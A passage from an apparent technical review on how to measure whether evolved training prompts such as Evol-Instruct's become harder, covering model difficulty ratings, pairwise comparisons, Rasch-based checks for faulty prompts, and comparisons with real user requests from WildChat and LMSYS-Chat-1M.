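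They then gave Claude Opus 5 several hundred other questions with known difficulties and asked it to write a guide to what made them hard. The guide corrected part of the error in the level of GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings, which spread out, reaching 88 on USMLE, and agreed better with five broad bands of difficulty. But its rank correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.35, and the other four commercial models also ranked questions slightly worse on both exams.

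A constant error matters less when a developer compares rounds of prompt evolution. If ChatGPT rates every prompt two points too low, the difference between round one and round four is still right. If it uses only part of the scale, the difference will look too small. An error that grows from round to round is more serious, and would occur if a model gave higher ratings to longer prompts or to model-written text. GPT-4o's ratings of its own programming problems suggest that it may rate model-written text higher.

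### Pairwise comparisons and models as examinees

A model may find it easier to choose the harder of two questions than to give either one a number. In a companion study, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, compared the two methods on the same medical exams. They converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A judged harder than B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

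This is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the test taker. The judge compared each question with at least 40 others and saw every pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the judge's choice in 14% to 31% of pairs, depending on the model and the exam, and those pairs counted as draws.

Pairwise comparison ranked the questions better in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam. The correlation for the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, rose from 0.35 to 0.42 on USMLE and from 0.41 to 0.44 on PANCE. For most judges, 10 to 15 comparisons per question gave about 95% of the correlation that 40 gave. More comparisons did not help a poor judge such as Gemma 3 27B, whose correlation on PANCE stayed at about 0.06.

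Even at ten comparisons per prompt, with each pair shown in both orders, 250,000 evolved prompts would require 2.5 million judgments. That is a quarter of the ten million answers that a 40-model panel would have to write, although a judgment can be much shorter than an answer. As with the Rasch model, the scale has no natural zero, so a developer would still need some prompts of known difficulty to set the level.

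A judge comparing a rewrite directly with its parent could simply choose the longer prompt as the harder one, because the rewrite is visibly an elaboration of the parent. Comparing each of them with the same set of unrelated prompts would be safer, since the judge would never see the two together, although a general preference for longer prompts would still affect the scores.

The same study also had 13 models answer the questions. Whether a model answered correctly correlated at most 0.27 with difficulty for people. The probability it gave to the correct option was more informative, at up to 0.33 on USMLE and 0.39 on PANCE, because it distinguishes a confident right answer from one that barely beat the other options. Xiong and colleagues then combined the best pairwise scores with simple features such as question length, and reached correlations of 0.43 and 0.45 on questions held back for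 testing. Adding the models' answers raised these to 0.45 and 0.48, gains small enough to be chance. A single direct rating from Claude Opus 5 did about as well as any combination, at 0.44 and 0.49.

### Difficulty for people and for models

These exam studies mostly test ratings against people's answers. A developer choosing training prompts usually needs to know what models will fail, and there is less evidence that ratings can predict this. Li and colleagues measured how often a model rated a question it had answered wrongly as harder than one it had answered correctly. The average across all the models was 56%, where chance would give 50%, and GPT-5 had the highest average, 67%. The models had seen the correct answers and were asked how hard the questions were for students, not for themselves, so the result may not show the lack of self-knowledge that Li and colleagues infer from it.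 It does show that a model's rating of difficulty for students is a poor predictor even of that model's own failures.

People's ideas of difficulty don't transfer well to models either. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty entirely from models' answers and then looked for features that went with it. They took published results from a public leaderboard, covering between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets, and fitted the Rasch model to each dataset separately. As a check, they divided the questions into ten levels of estimated difficulty and tried them on Qwen3 models that hadn't been in the panel. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. (They also used the levels in training experiments.)

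The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated at 0.49 with estimated difficulty in GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, but at −0.08 in MATH, a harder set. Answer length correlated at 0.56 with difficulty in MATH and at −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. School grade was weakly and positively related to difficulty in ARC, a set of science questions, while most of the human measures in MMLU-Pro were unrelated or negatively related to it. Experts' ratings of the ARC questions as easy, medium or hard were only weakly related to which questions models failed.

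Paquin and Jain found that many leaderboard models are closely related, so the thousands of entries behind these correlations represent far fewer distinct models. The correlations also compare unrelated questions. A six-step problem may be easier than a different three-step problem, even though adding a step to either could make it harder. So although the results show that a developer can't use the number of steps or the length of the answer as a general measure of difficulty, they don't show that Evol-Instruct's operation of requiring more reasoning steps fails.

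Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared how difficult about 4,000 competition mathematics problems were for students and for several language models. They used difficulty values estimated from students' answers and the models' success rates. Linear formulas fitted to a model's activations just before it began its answer predicted the order of difficulty for students well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64.

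Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the test for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, at three levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, the difficulty that the formula predicted for the model had a correlation of about 0.65 with difficulty for students. At high effort, the correlation was about 0.45. They conclude that difficulty for models and difficulty for students diverge as a model reasons more. Part of the decline may be noise, since they had only five attempts per problem from this model, and at high effort it failed few problems. But at every level the formula predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty values did. A formula like this can reduce the number of answers to collect, but it still needs some of the model's answers to learn from.

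### Choosing the right target

Difficulty for people is the right target when people have to work with the prompt or its answers. In preference training, for example, a person may have to decide which of two answers is better. If the prompt asks for a proof that the person can't follow, the comparison will be unreliable, even if every current model can write the proof. Human difficulty also matters if a developer wants a training set to include tasks that people find hard.

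Difficulty for models matters when a developer is deciding what a model can learn from a prompt. The relevant model depends on the training method. In Evol-Instruct, ChatGPT wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning, so the developer first needs to know whether ChatGPT could answer a prompt correctly. In reinforcement learning, the developer needs to know the current pass rate of the model being trained. To find out whether prompts from the fourth round of evolution are harder than those from the first, a developer needs to test a panel of models, because a single model may have unusual strengths.

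Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, conclude that human difficulty labels give a steadier signal than labels derived from models' performance. They fitted similar formulas to a small mathematics model during reinforcement learning. As the model improved, the formula for human difficulty became more accurate and the formula for performance-based difficulty became less accurate. A steady signal is useful for a permanent label, but a permanent label can't show when a prompt has become too easy for the model in training.

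Pass rates are noisy as well. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, examined the common practice of calling a prompt hard if the model solves it no more than 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 attempts at each of 1,023 mathematics problems, two separate measurements of the same small Qwen model produced sets of hard prompts with an overlap of 0.63 to 0.73 (the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in either). If the two sets were the same size, 16% to 23% of the prompts in one were missing from the other. An overlap of 0.90 would take an estimated 242 attempts per problem.

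Many attempts are needed because a model that solves a prompt 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts, which can easily make the prompt look impossible. Chakma and colleagues applied a published rule that drops a prompt if any of several training runs (five in their case) never produced a correct answer to it. The rule removed 218 prompts, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in a later test with 128 attempts each. Most of the disagreement between measurements involved prompts close to the 10% cutoff, so a developer with a limited budget should use a few attempts to find those prompts and most of the remaining attempts to test them further.

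## Whether evolved prompts become harder, or only longer or faulty

The simplest way to check whether rewriting makes prompts harder is to compare each seed with its own rewrite. Sun and colleagues did this with programming problems when they introduced CodeEvo. Five people with programming experience rated each seed problem, its Evol-Instruct rewrite and its CodeEvo rewrite from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). CodeEvo's rewrites had the highest average rating, about 3.5, followed by Evol-Instruct's and then the seeds. Evol-Instruct raised the average rating, but Sun and colleagues conclude that it didn't consistently make problems harder.

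This is weak evidence against Evol-Instruct, since it comes from only five raters and from the developers of a rival method. The raters also didn't try to solve the problems. They were instructed to rate how hard each problem seemed and to consider clarity as well as complexity, so an unclear problem could get a higher rating than a clear one that takes just as much work. The instructions also described some of the problems as coming from "a new framework", which may have led raters to expect more of them.

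In another of CodeEvo's chains, the rewritten problem looks harder than it is. The seed asks for a program that rearranges a list of numbers into the next larger order, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 3, 2, using only a fixed amount of extra memory. The first rewrite drops the memory limit and adds that the program must handle repeated numbers efficiently and that the last element must point back to the first. The standard solution already handles repeated numbers, and the other requirement makes no sense because the numbers are still in an array, where elements don't point to anything. The second rewrite replaces the array with a doubly linked list of up to 1,000 numbers, and joining the ends of such a list takes only a line or two of code. A reader could reasonably rate this last version as harder because it mentions repeated numbers, circular links and a linked list, but it would be hardly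 any harder for a programmer who knows the standard solution.

### Asking a model for difficulty

Model-written questions can also satisfy human judges and still be easier for models. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). Sixteen language-technology researchers judged six kinds of material from the tests, including questions and edited passages. For four of the six, they rated GPT-4 Turbo's versions valid more often than the human-written originals. For example, they rated 64.5% of its CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones.

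Five models then took both versions of the tests. They averaged 81% accuracy on the model-written CondaQA questions and 74% on the human-written ones. On DROP, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer, the averages were 82 and 61. All five models did better on GPT-4 Turbo's questions in both tests, so the gap wasn't just due to a model doing well on questions it wrote. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception on a stricter measure, which required a model to answer a CondaQA question correctly for all four versions of a passage. It did so for 51% of the human-written sets but only 36% of the model-written ones.

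The edits in DROP closest to prompt evolution add a reasoning step to a question. On average, models got both the original and the edited question right for 34% of the human-written pairs and 53% of the model-written ones. This comparison includes only valid model-written edits. In the sample used for the human study, one of the researchers accepted just 53% of GPT-4 Turbo's added reasoning steps, the lowest share for any kind of material. GPT-4 Turbo thus often failed to add a valid reasoning step, and the valid steps it did add were relatively easy.

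These results don't show that rewriting fails to raise difficulty, because Gill and colleagues had refined their instructions to produce questions that were valid rather than especially hard. They also dropped generated questions when the people answering them disagreed. If the original tests still contained some ambiguous questions, faults in those human-written questions would explain part of the gap.

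Asking for a difficulty level doesn't produce a uniform one either. In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B write new mathematics problems by combining concepts from problems that another model had failed, and always asked for competition level. Four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then each attempted the problems written for them. Only about 35% of the problems had an accuracy between 25% and 75%, and the two largest groups were problems that the model always got right and problems that it always got wrong.

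If the problems' difficulties were normally distributed around the model's ability, the standard deviation would have to be about 2.4 logits to produce this result. The model would then solve a problem one standard deviation easier than the middle 92% of the time, and one equally far on the harder side 8% of the time. Some of the spread must come from the model's particular strengths and from faulty problems, and rewriting a known seed may give more control than writing a new problem from a list of concepts. Still, problems written for one requested level varied in difficulty by much more than a developer would hope to gain from one round of rewriting.

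The problems were easier when a model wrote them for itself. Qwen2.5-14B always solved nearly half of the problems it wrote. Similarly, GPT-4o tried to write Hard programming problems but then rated almost all of them Medium.

Many of the problems in Liang and colleagues' study were also longer than necessary. Two language models checked the problems for quality and rejected 78%, mostly for redundant or overly elaborate wording. In one rejected problem of more than 100 words, the solver must count the ways to paint ten houses in three colors if neighboring houses must differ and one end house is red. Each of the other nine houses has two possible colors, so the answer is 2^9, or 512. The problem includes instructions to use "combinatorial analysis" and to consider patterns such as red, blue, red, but these don't make the calculation harder.

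### Difficulty built into the problem

Systems that control a specific part of the problem get better results. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses families of logic puzzles, each with one program that writes puzzles and another that checks the answers. The first program takes a number, d, that controls how much the solver has to work through, such as the size of a network or the density of the constraints. In one family, the solver has to find the slowest path for a signal through a circuit, so a larger d could mean more components.

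DeepSeek-V3.1 and Doubao 1.6 both became less accurate when d rose from 5 to 7, and again when it rose to 10. From d = 7 to d = 10, DeepSeek's accuracy on the model-written families fell from 69% to 57% and Doubao's from 67% to 49%. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 55 puzzles, which would give each a standard error of six or seven points, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. But on the human-written families, the share of puzzles that DeepSeek solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 64% to 70% between the same two levels.

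The same study also shows that more complex programs don't necessarily produce harder puzzles. Liu and colleagues had language models rewrite the families by changing the programs' rules. The rewritten programs had far more decision points (an average of 57 to 94, depending on the rewriting model, compared with 28 in the originals), but the puzzles were about as difficult as before. Doubao's accuracy was 60.5% on the originals and 58.8% on the versions by OpenAI's o4-mini. Liu and colleagues wanted similar difficulty so that they could compare the two collections in training. They also rejected a family if fewer than three of five independent solvers agreed with its answers. A developer who judged difficulty by the complexity of the code would have wrongly concluded that the puzzles had become much harder.

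*GRADS* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares structural control with simply asking for difficult questions. The questions require a model to search large collections of software reports, particle-physics notes and security records. The GRADS system draws a graph of the facts needed for an answer and counts the steps in the longest chain in which each fact depends on the one before. It rates a question Easy if this chain has up to three steps, Medium if it has four or five, and Hard if it has eight or more.

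Suppose a question asks which release of a program first fixed a certain crash. The solver has to find the report of the crash, then the change that fixed it, and then the release that included the change. If the crash report already names the release, the solver can skip the middle step, no matter how long the question's description of that step is. GRADS therefore counts a link between two facts only if a language model judges that the later fact cannot be derived without the earlier one.

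Yang and colleagues also ran a version without the graph, in which they only asked for a given difficulty. They ran two published methods as well, TaskCraft and WebShaper. The table shows their results averaged over the three collections. A score of 1 means the solver, Claude Opus 4.8, gave a complete answer. The last column shows the average chain length in questions requested as Hard.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Chain at Hard |
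|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADS | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 10.3 |
| Request only | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 5.4 |
| TaskCraft | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| WebShaper | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.8 |

Each score comes from 60 questions. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 0.35, a difference between two columns has a standard error of about 0.06. The drop of 0.25 for GRADS is much larger than that, while the drop of 0.06 with a simple request could easily be due to chance.

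The simple request lengthened the chains from an average of 2.7 steps for Easy to 5.4 for Hard, but they never got near eight. The questions it produced as Hard had about the same average score as GRADS's Medium questions, whose chains averaged 4.8 steps. This suggests that without a graph, the model wrote questions of medium length and difficulty when asked for hard ones, rather than a different kind of hard question, and nothing in the process corrected it.

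Structural control therefore seems to explain a good part of the contrast, but GRADS also benefits from discarding questions whose chains don't have the requested length. Opus 4.8 wrote the questions, answered them and marked the answers, which could affect the scores in ways that are hard to predict. Some methods have also raised difficulty without a graph, such as the larger rewrites of command-line tasks and RIDE's trained rewriter. Prompts probably become harder when each change is large enough and the solver can't avoid the extra work.

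A developer could apply part of this idea to ordinary evolved prompts. An essay or a dinner menu has no chain of facts to count, but the developer can easily check how many answers to the old prompt already satisfy a new constraint. If 95% of a model's menus already include a vegetable dish, requiring one makes the prompt almost no harder. This check can't measure how hard it is to meet a constraint that excludes many answers, but it would catch many rewrites that only make a prompt longer.

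### When a small model rewrites the prompts

In *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that a smaller model wrote harder prompts than a larger one, as rated by Qwen2.5-72B. They ran three rounds of Evol-Instruct from the same seeds, once with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and once with a 70-billion-parameter one. The small model's second-round prompts were rated harder than the large model's third-round prompts. In the third round, nearly 70% of the small model's rewrites of Alpaca prompts were rated "very hard".

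Hui and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model spreading its probability over more possible next words, which they think leads to more varied and complex prompts. The larger model tends to put a high probability on a single word. Their explanation is plausible, but a wider spread also makes bad word choices more likely. With only 8 billion parameters, the smaller model may also be worse at taking existing requirements into account when it adds another. Hui and colleagues themselves describe its third-round prompts as difficult to understand.

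Without measurements of how often models could answer the prompts, "very hard" could mean that a prompt requires a lot of reasoning or that its request is unclear. A model trained on the small model's third-round prompts did worse at following instructions and writing code than one trained on its second-round prompts, but this could be because the third-round prompts were too hard or because they were too confused. A better test would be to give both sets of prompts to the same panel of models and look at which ones fail.

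### Telling hard prompts from faulty ones

A low pass rate doesn't establish whether a problem is hard or faulty, as some of Liang and colleagues' examples show. They present one geometry problem as hard because the model's answer matched the key only 6.25% of the time. But the problem is impossible, because it states that a line is tangent to a circle when the line passes through the circle's center. In another problem, which they label unsolvable and on which the model never matched the key, the midpoint of a side divides it into two parts that differ in length by 3. A filter that kept every problem with at least one success would leave the first problem in the training set.

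Faulty and hard prompts both cause more failures, but they usually differ in which models fail. In the invented example below, 40 models attempt two prompts once each. The columns divide the models into four groups of ten by their scores on a large set of other prompts. The first row gives the number of passes that the Rasch model predicts for a prompt with 12 passes overall, if the groups have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

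| | Weakest | Second | Third | Strongest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 12 |
| Prompt A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Prompt B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

Both prompts have a pass rate of 30%, so the Rasch model, which uses only the total number of passes, gives both a difficulty of about 1.1 logits. But prompt A is hard in the ordinary sense, while prompt B is faulty. For example, prompt B might ask how a price changes if it rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, with an answer key that wrongly has it returning to its original value. Weak models pass because they make the same mistake, while strong models fail because they correctly answer that the price ends up 4% lower.

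Discrimination measures this difference. One simple estimate is the correlation between success on the prompt and the models' scores on the other prompts. If we number the groups from 1 to 4 and use those numbers as the scores, the correlation is 0.59 for prompt A and −0.34 for prompt B. The two-parameter model would also give A a steep positive slope and B a negative one. An ambiguous prompt, or one with a random answer key, would more often have a correlation near zero.

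A fit check instead measures how surprising the individual answers are. Each answer contributes the squared difference between the result (1 or 0) and the predicted chance of success, p, divided by p(1 − p). For a model in the weakest group, which has a 7% chance of passing, a failure contributes only 0.08 and a pass about 13. The average over all the answers should be close to 1 when the Rasch model fits. It is 0.7 for prompt A and 2.7 for prompt B, mostly because five of the weakest models passed B. Test designers inspect items with averages well above 1.

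Inspecting prompts with strange results is better than deleting them automatically, because sound prompts can produce strange results. For example, the car wash question is sound, but GPT-5.2 did worse on it than the older GPT-5. A prompt in Welsh might favor a few otherwise weak models that happen to have trained on a lot of Welsh. Correlations also vary by chance. With 40 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.16, so a developer who discarded every prompt with a negative correlation would lose some good ones.

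Neither check works if every model fails, because an impossible prompt then looks the same as one slightly beyond the best model. A developer can still compare the wrong answers. If ten strong models from different companies all give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key is probably wrong. If they give ten different answers, the prompt may be hard or ambiguous, and someone has to read it. Evol-Instruct discards a prompt without this review if the model responds with a short apology.

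Researchers can also check a whole round of rewriting, without identifying individual faults, by comparing its effect on a strong model and a weak one. Suppose a round makes 20% of the prompts impossible and leaves the rest as difficult as before. A model that passed 80% of the prompts will now pass 64%, and one that passed 20% will pass 16%, so both lose a fifth of their successes. If the round instead makes every prompt one logit harder, the strong model falls to about 60% and the weak one to about 8%, so the weak model loses a much larger share of its successes.

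Yang and colleagues gave the GRADS questions to three models, which allows a rough version of this test. Between Easy and Hard, the average score fell from 0.74 to 0.49 for Opus 4.8, from 0.42 to 0.21 for Sonnet 4 and from 0.23 to 0.11 for Qwen3.5-4B. In logits, the drops are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, close to the equal drops expected under the Rasch model. Impossible questions alone would lower every score by the same proportion, but Opus 4.8 lost 34% of its score while the others lost 50% and 53%. Most of the change therefore seems to be real difficulty. The conversion to logits is approximate because the scores include partial credit, and Opus 4.8 may have had an advantage on questions it wrote itself.

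The same comparison would work for Evol-Instruct. A developer would need only a strong model, a weak model, and a few hundred prompts from the first and last rounds.

### Faults that come with harder prompts

Faults are common enough in evolved collections to affect the results. Sun and colleagues examined programming prompts written with Evol-Instruct's instructions, and solutions to them by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the solutions didn't run or failed the tests supplied with them. Sun and colleagues blame both vague or inconsistent prompts and the lack of checks on the code. A failed program doesn't prove that the prompt was faulty, because the solution or the tests could be wrong instead. In a separate manual check, CodeEvo's prompts were solvable more often than Evol-Instruct's.

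Even a system with much stronger checks lets some faults through. A human audit of 100 of Liu and colleagues' evolved puzzle families found 85 that were usable, including seven with minor problems. In five of the other 15, the code enforced a different rule from the one in the text. For example, the text allowed swaps in both directions, but the code allowed them in only one. All three checking programs agreed in these cases because they all used the same mistaken rule, so they would mark a strong model wrong for following the text carefully.

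Removing prompts with very low pass rates gets rid of some faulty prompts, but also some sound ones that are hard. Liang and colleagues tested this on 500 human-written mathematics problems with known answers, using a weaker model's most common answer as the answer key for a stronger model. They first kept the 444 problems for which that answer made up more than half of the weaker model's replies, and the key was right for 94.4% of these. They then removed 37 of the 444 because the stronger model agreed with the key in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, which raised the figure to 97.5%. So roughly 15 of the 37 had a wrong key. The other 22 or so were sound problems that the stronger model usually failed to solve, and a developer trying to raise difficulty would want to keep them.

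Wrong keys can also become more common over the rounds. In *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model writes questions about images and another answers each question several times. The most common answer becomes the key. The question writer gets the highest reward when that answer makes up half of the replies and no reward when all the replies agree, so it learns to write questions that leave the other copy uncertain. *VisPlay* used a separate model, ChatGLM-Flash, to estimate the share of correct keys, which fell from 72% in the first round to 65% in the second and 61% in the third.

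The questions became only slightly harder. When scored against correct answers rather than the generated keys, the original model's accuracy was 39% on the first round's questions and 36% on the third's, a drop of about 0.13 logits. A developer who used the generated keys could have seen a much larger drop. If errors in the keys were unrelated to the model's errors, and its wrong answers never matched a wrong key, its pass rate would have fallen from 28% to 22%, or about 0.33 logits. Errors in the keys would then account for more than half of the apparent gain in difficulty. Their actual effect could be smaller or larger, because the model's errors and those in the keys are probably related.

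This risk comes from using uncertainty to measure difficulty. A question about how many people are in a photograph too blurry for anyone to count them may divide the answers as evenly as a hard question with a clear answer, and the question writer gets the same reward for both. He et al. also kept only questions whose most common answer made up 25% to 75% of the replies. This removes the easiest questions, but their answer keys are also the most likely to be right.

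## Evolved prompts compared with real user requests

An evolved prompt can be hard and free of faults yet unlike anything people ask. Measuring the difference requires a record of real requests. Companies that run large chatbots keep most of their records private, so outside researchers rely mainly on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### Public records of real requests

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations, with more than 2.5 million turns, from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations. It also includes each user's country, state and scrambled IP address. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, from 210,000 IP addresses. The conversations took place on a demonstration site for Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and on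 Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models.

People who visit a site to compare models have a reason to try trick questions. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. WildChat's visitors used a page on Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, so they were probably more technical than most ChatGPT users. Both collections probably include few people who only use a phone app or whose employer gives them a private assistant. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public datasets lean toward casual use.

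The two collections also differ from each other. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring them, found a cluster of requests in WildChat for help writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A set of evolved prompts could therefore look more or less realistic depending on which collection a developer compares it with.

Newer data isn't necessarily better. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a larger release of WildChat that runs to July 2025, but kept only conversations from before September 2024. This excluded most of the huge late spikes in daily conversations, which didn't look like ordinary conversation. A developer who does the same gets cleaner requests, but they are more than two years old.

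### What people ask now

ChatGPT requests changed a lot between July 2024 and September 2026, the period covered by the message sample in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Writing fell from 34% to 21% of requests over that time (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1%, while only 4.6% of requests are for coding help. Information seeking accounts for about one message in five (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

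These figures exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they probably understate business and technical use. Some of the decline in coding help may be due to programmers moving to Codex. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to request a finished task or product at work as outside it. It also reports that 7.8% of messages are requests involving images and other media, which a set of text-only evolved prompts does not include.

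In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations with its model Claude by what they produced. The most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half on weekends, so the mix of requests a developer samples depends partly on the day. Usage has also become less concentrated. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, while usage became simpler.

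None of these reports gives pass rates. The closest measure is Anthropic's estimate of the years of education needed to understand each prompt. It was under 10 years for prompts that led to recipes or guidance, and over 16 for those that led to academic papers. But a prompt can be easy to read and hard to answer, like the question about walking to the car wash.

### Two results that seem to conflict

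Xu and colleagues (2023) found that evolved prompts were harder than requests ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT. In its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA concluded that real requests were harder than synthetic ones. It had Mixtral, an open model, answer both kinds of prompts, then scored the answers for helpfulness with its own reward model. Answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher on average. NVIDIA reasoned that simple prompts are easier to answer helpfully, so the real requests must be more difficult and complex.

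| | *WizardLM* | *Nemotron-4* |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Synthetic prompts | Evolved for up to four rounds | Written from a topic, then refined once |
| Yardstick | ChatGPT's rating of the prompt | Reward score of Mixtral's answer |
| Harder set | Synthetic | Real |

The synthetic prompts were quite different. NVIDIA gathered about 3,000 topics, had Mixtral write a question or a writing task for each, and then asked it to add detail because the first versions were very short. Its examples of first versions include "What is machine learning?" One refinement of a question like that may well leave it easier than a typical real request, while four rounds of Evol-Instruct could make it harder. Both results could then be right. (NVIDIA did use evolution for its programming data, borrowing *WizardCoder*'s operations, but those prompts weren't part of this comparison.)

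The difficulty measures could also give opposite results on the same prompts. For example, a user might write "fix the second part" and forget to paste the text. ChatGPT would probably rate this request as very easy, since it is short and needs no special knowledge. But Mixtral could only guess or ask for the text, and a reward model might give either response a low score. If such messages are common in real conversations, they will make real requests look easy when difficulty is measured by ChatGPT's ratings but hard when it is measured by reward scores.

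Neither ChatGPT's difficulty ratings nor the helpfulness scores of Mixtral's answers are reliable enough to establish whether evolved prompts are harder than real user requests. ChatGPT wrote the evolved prompts that it rated, so its ratings partly reflect the standard of difficulty it used to write them. Mixtral also wrote the synthetic prompts that it answered, which probably gave it an advantage on them. Some LMSYS requests are ones a model should refuse, and a refusal can earn a low helpfulness score even though refusing was easy.

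### What a common scale would settle

A better comparison would give the evolved prompts and the real requests to the same models and grade every answer by the same rules. *WildChat-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) provides answers to WildChat's prompts from more than 50 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 104 billion parameters, so those models may only need to answer a sample of evolved prompts before grading.

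Suppose a developer takes 500 prompts from WildChat and 500 evolved ones, and difficulty has a standard deviation of 1.5 logits within each set. The difference in average difficulty would have a standard error of about 0.1 logits, small enough to detect any gap that matters in practice. With 50 models, the comparison takes 25,000 new answers and 50,000 marks. Each further set of 500 prompts, such as ShareGPT's requests or NVIDIA's synthetic ones, would need another 25,000 answers.

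The two results would be compatible if NVIDIA's prompts were easiest, real requests were harder, and fourth-round evolved prompts were hardest. If real requests were harder than even the fourth-round prompts, ChatGPT's ratings would have been misleading. The developer should also check whether the prompts separate strong models from weak ones, since both may fail on a request with missing text.

The marking rules need to be worked out before the comparison starts. Vague requests will look very hard if the judge fails every answer that asks the user a question, and trivial if it accepts every such answer. The judge should probably accept a question only when the missing information would change the answer.

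### Missing context and vague aims

Evol-Instruct is meant to avoid vague prompts. Its instructions require each rewrite to be reasonable and understandable to people, and the program discards prompts that a model answers with a short apology. This makes sense for quality control, but it also removes the vague requests that real users send. A model trained only on complete requests gets no practice at noticing when something is missing.

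One of the six operations, which adds tables, code or other input, tries to imitate a user's circumstances. Xu and colleagues gave ChatGPT worked examples of it that read like posts on a programming forum. In one, the request "Shell scp file" becomes a message from someone who wants to copy a file from a remote server. Only port 80 is open, and the message includes the command the person tried and the resulting error. This is much closer to how people ask for help than an arbitrary constraint. But the rewriting model has to invent the circumstances, and an invented error message may not match the code that supposedly caused it.

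People also have persistent habits of phrasing. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat sessions by 7,955 users. They used a version of the data that separates the task from its context, any role the user assigns to the model, and the wording of the request. Users assigned a role in fewer than 10% of sessions. They settled on a small set of phrasings within a handful of sessions and used them for very different tasks. Phrases from a user's early sessions recurred 5 to 50 times as often as would otherwise be expected.

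Much of the variety in real wording comes from having many users, each with fixed habits. ChatGPT wrote every rewrite in the original Evol-Instruct collection, using a few fixed instructions. Adding more topics or more rounds of rewriting doesn't supply the missing variety in wording. WildChat also contains ambiguous requests and messages that switch between languages, which a rewriting model is unlikely to produce unless asked to.

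A single prompt may be only the start of a request. The English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M averages 1.9 user messages per conversation, but Anthropic found that the median Claude conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. An evolved prompt that lists five constraints at once differs from a conversation in which the user adds the fifth after seeing four drafts. In the conversation, the model also has to select what to keep from the earlier drafts, and its input includes any mistakes it made in them.

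NVIDIA created some two- and three-turn conversations by having models write the user's messages. It deleted phrases such as "Thank you for ..." from these messages to make them look more like real ones.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* that models still write users who are too polite. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had a model summarize what each user wanted. Each of 24 simulators then played the user with that goal in a conversation with an assistant model.

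Mehri and colleagues used another model to describe how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. They sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the distributions of real and simulated users across them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. As a baseline, they compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

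| Users compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |

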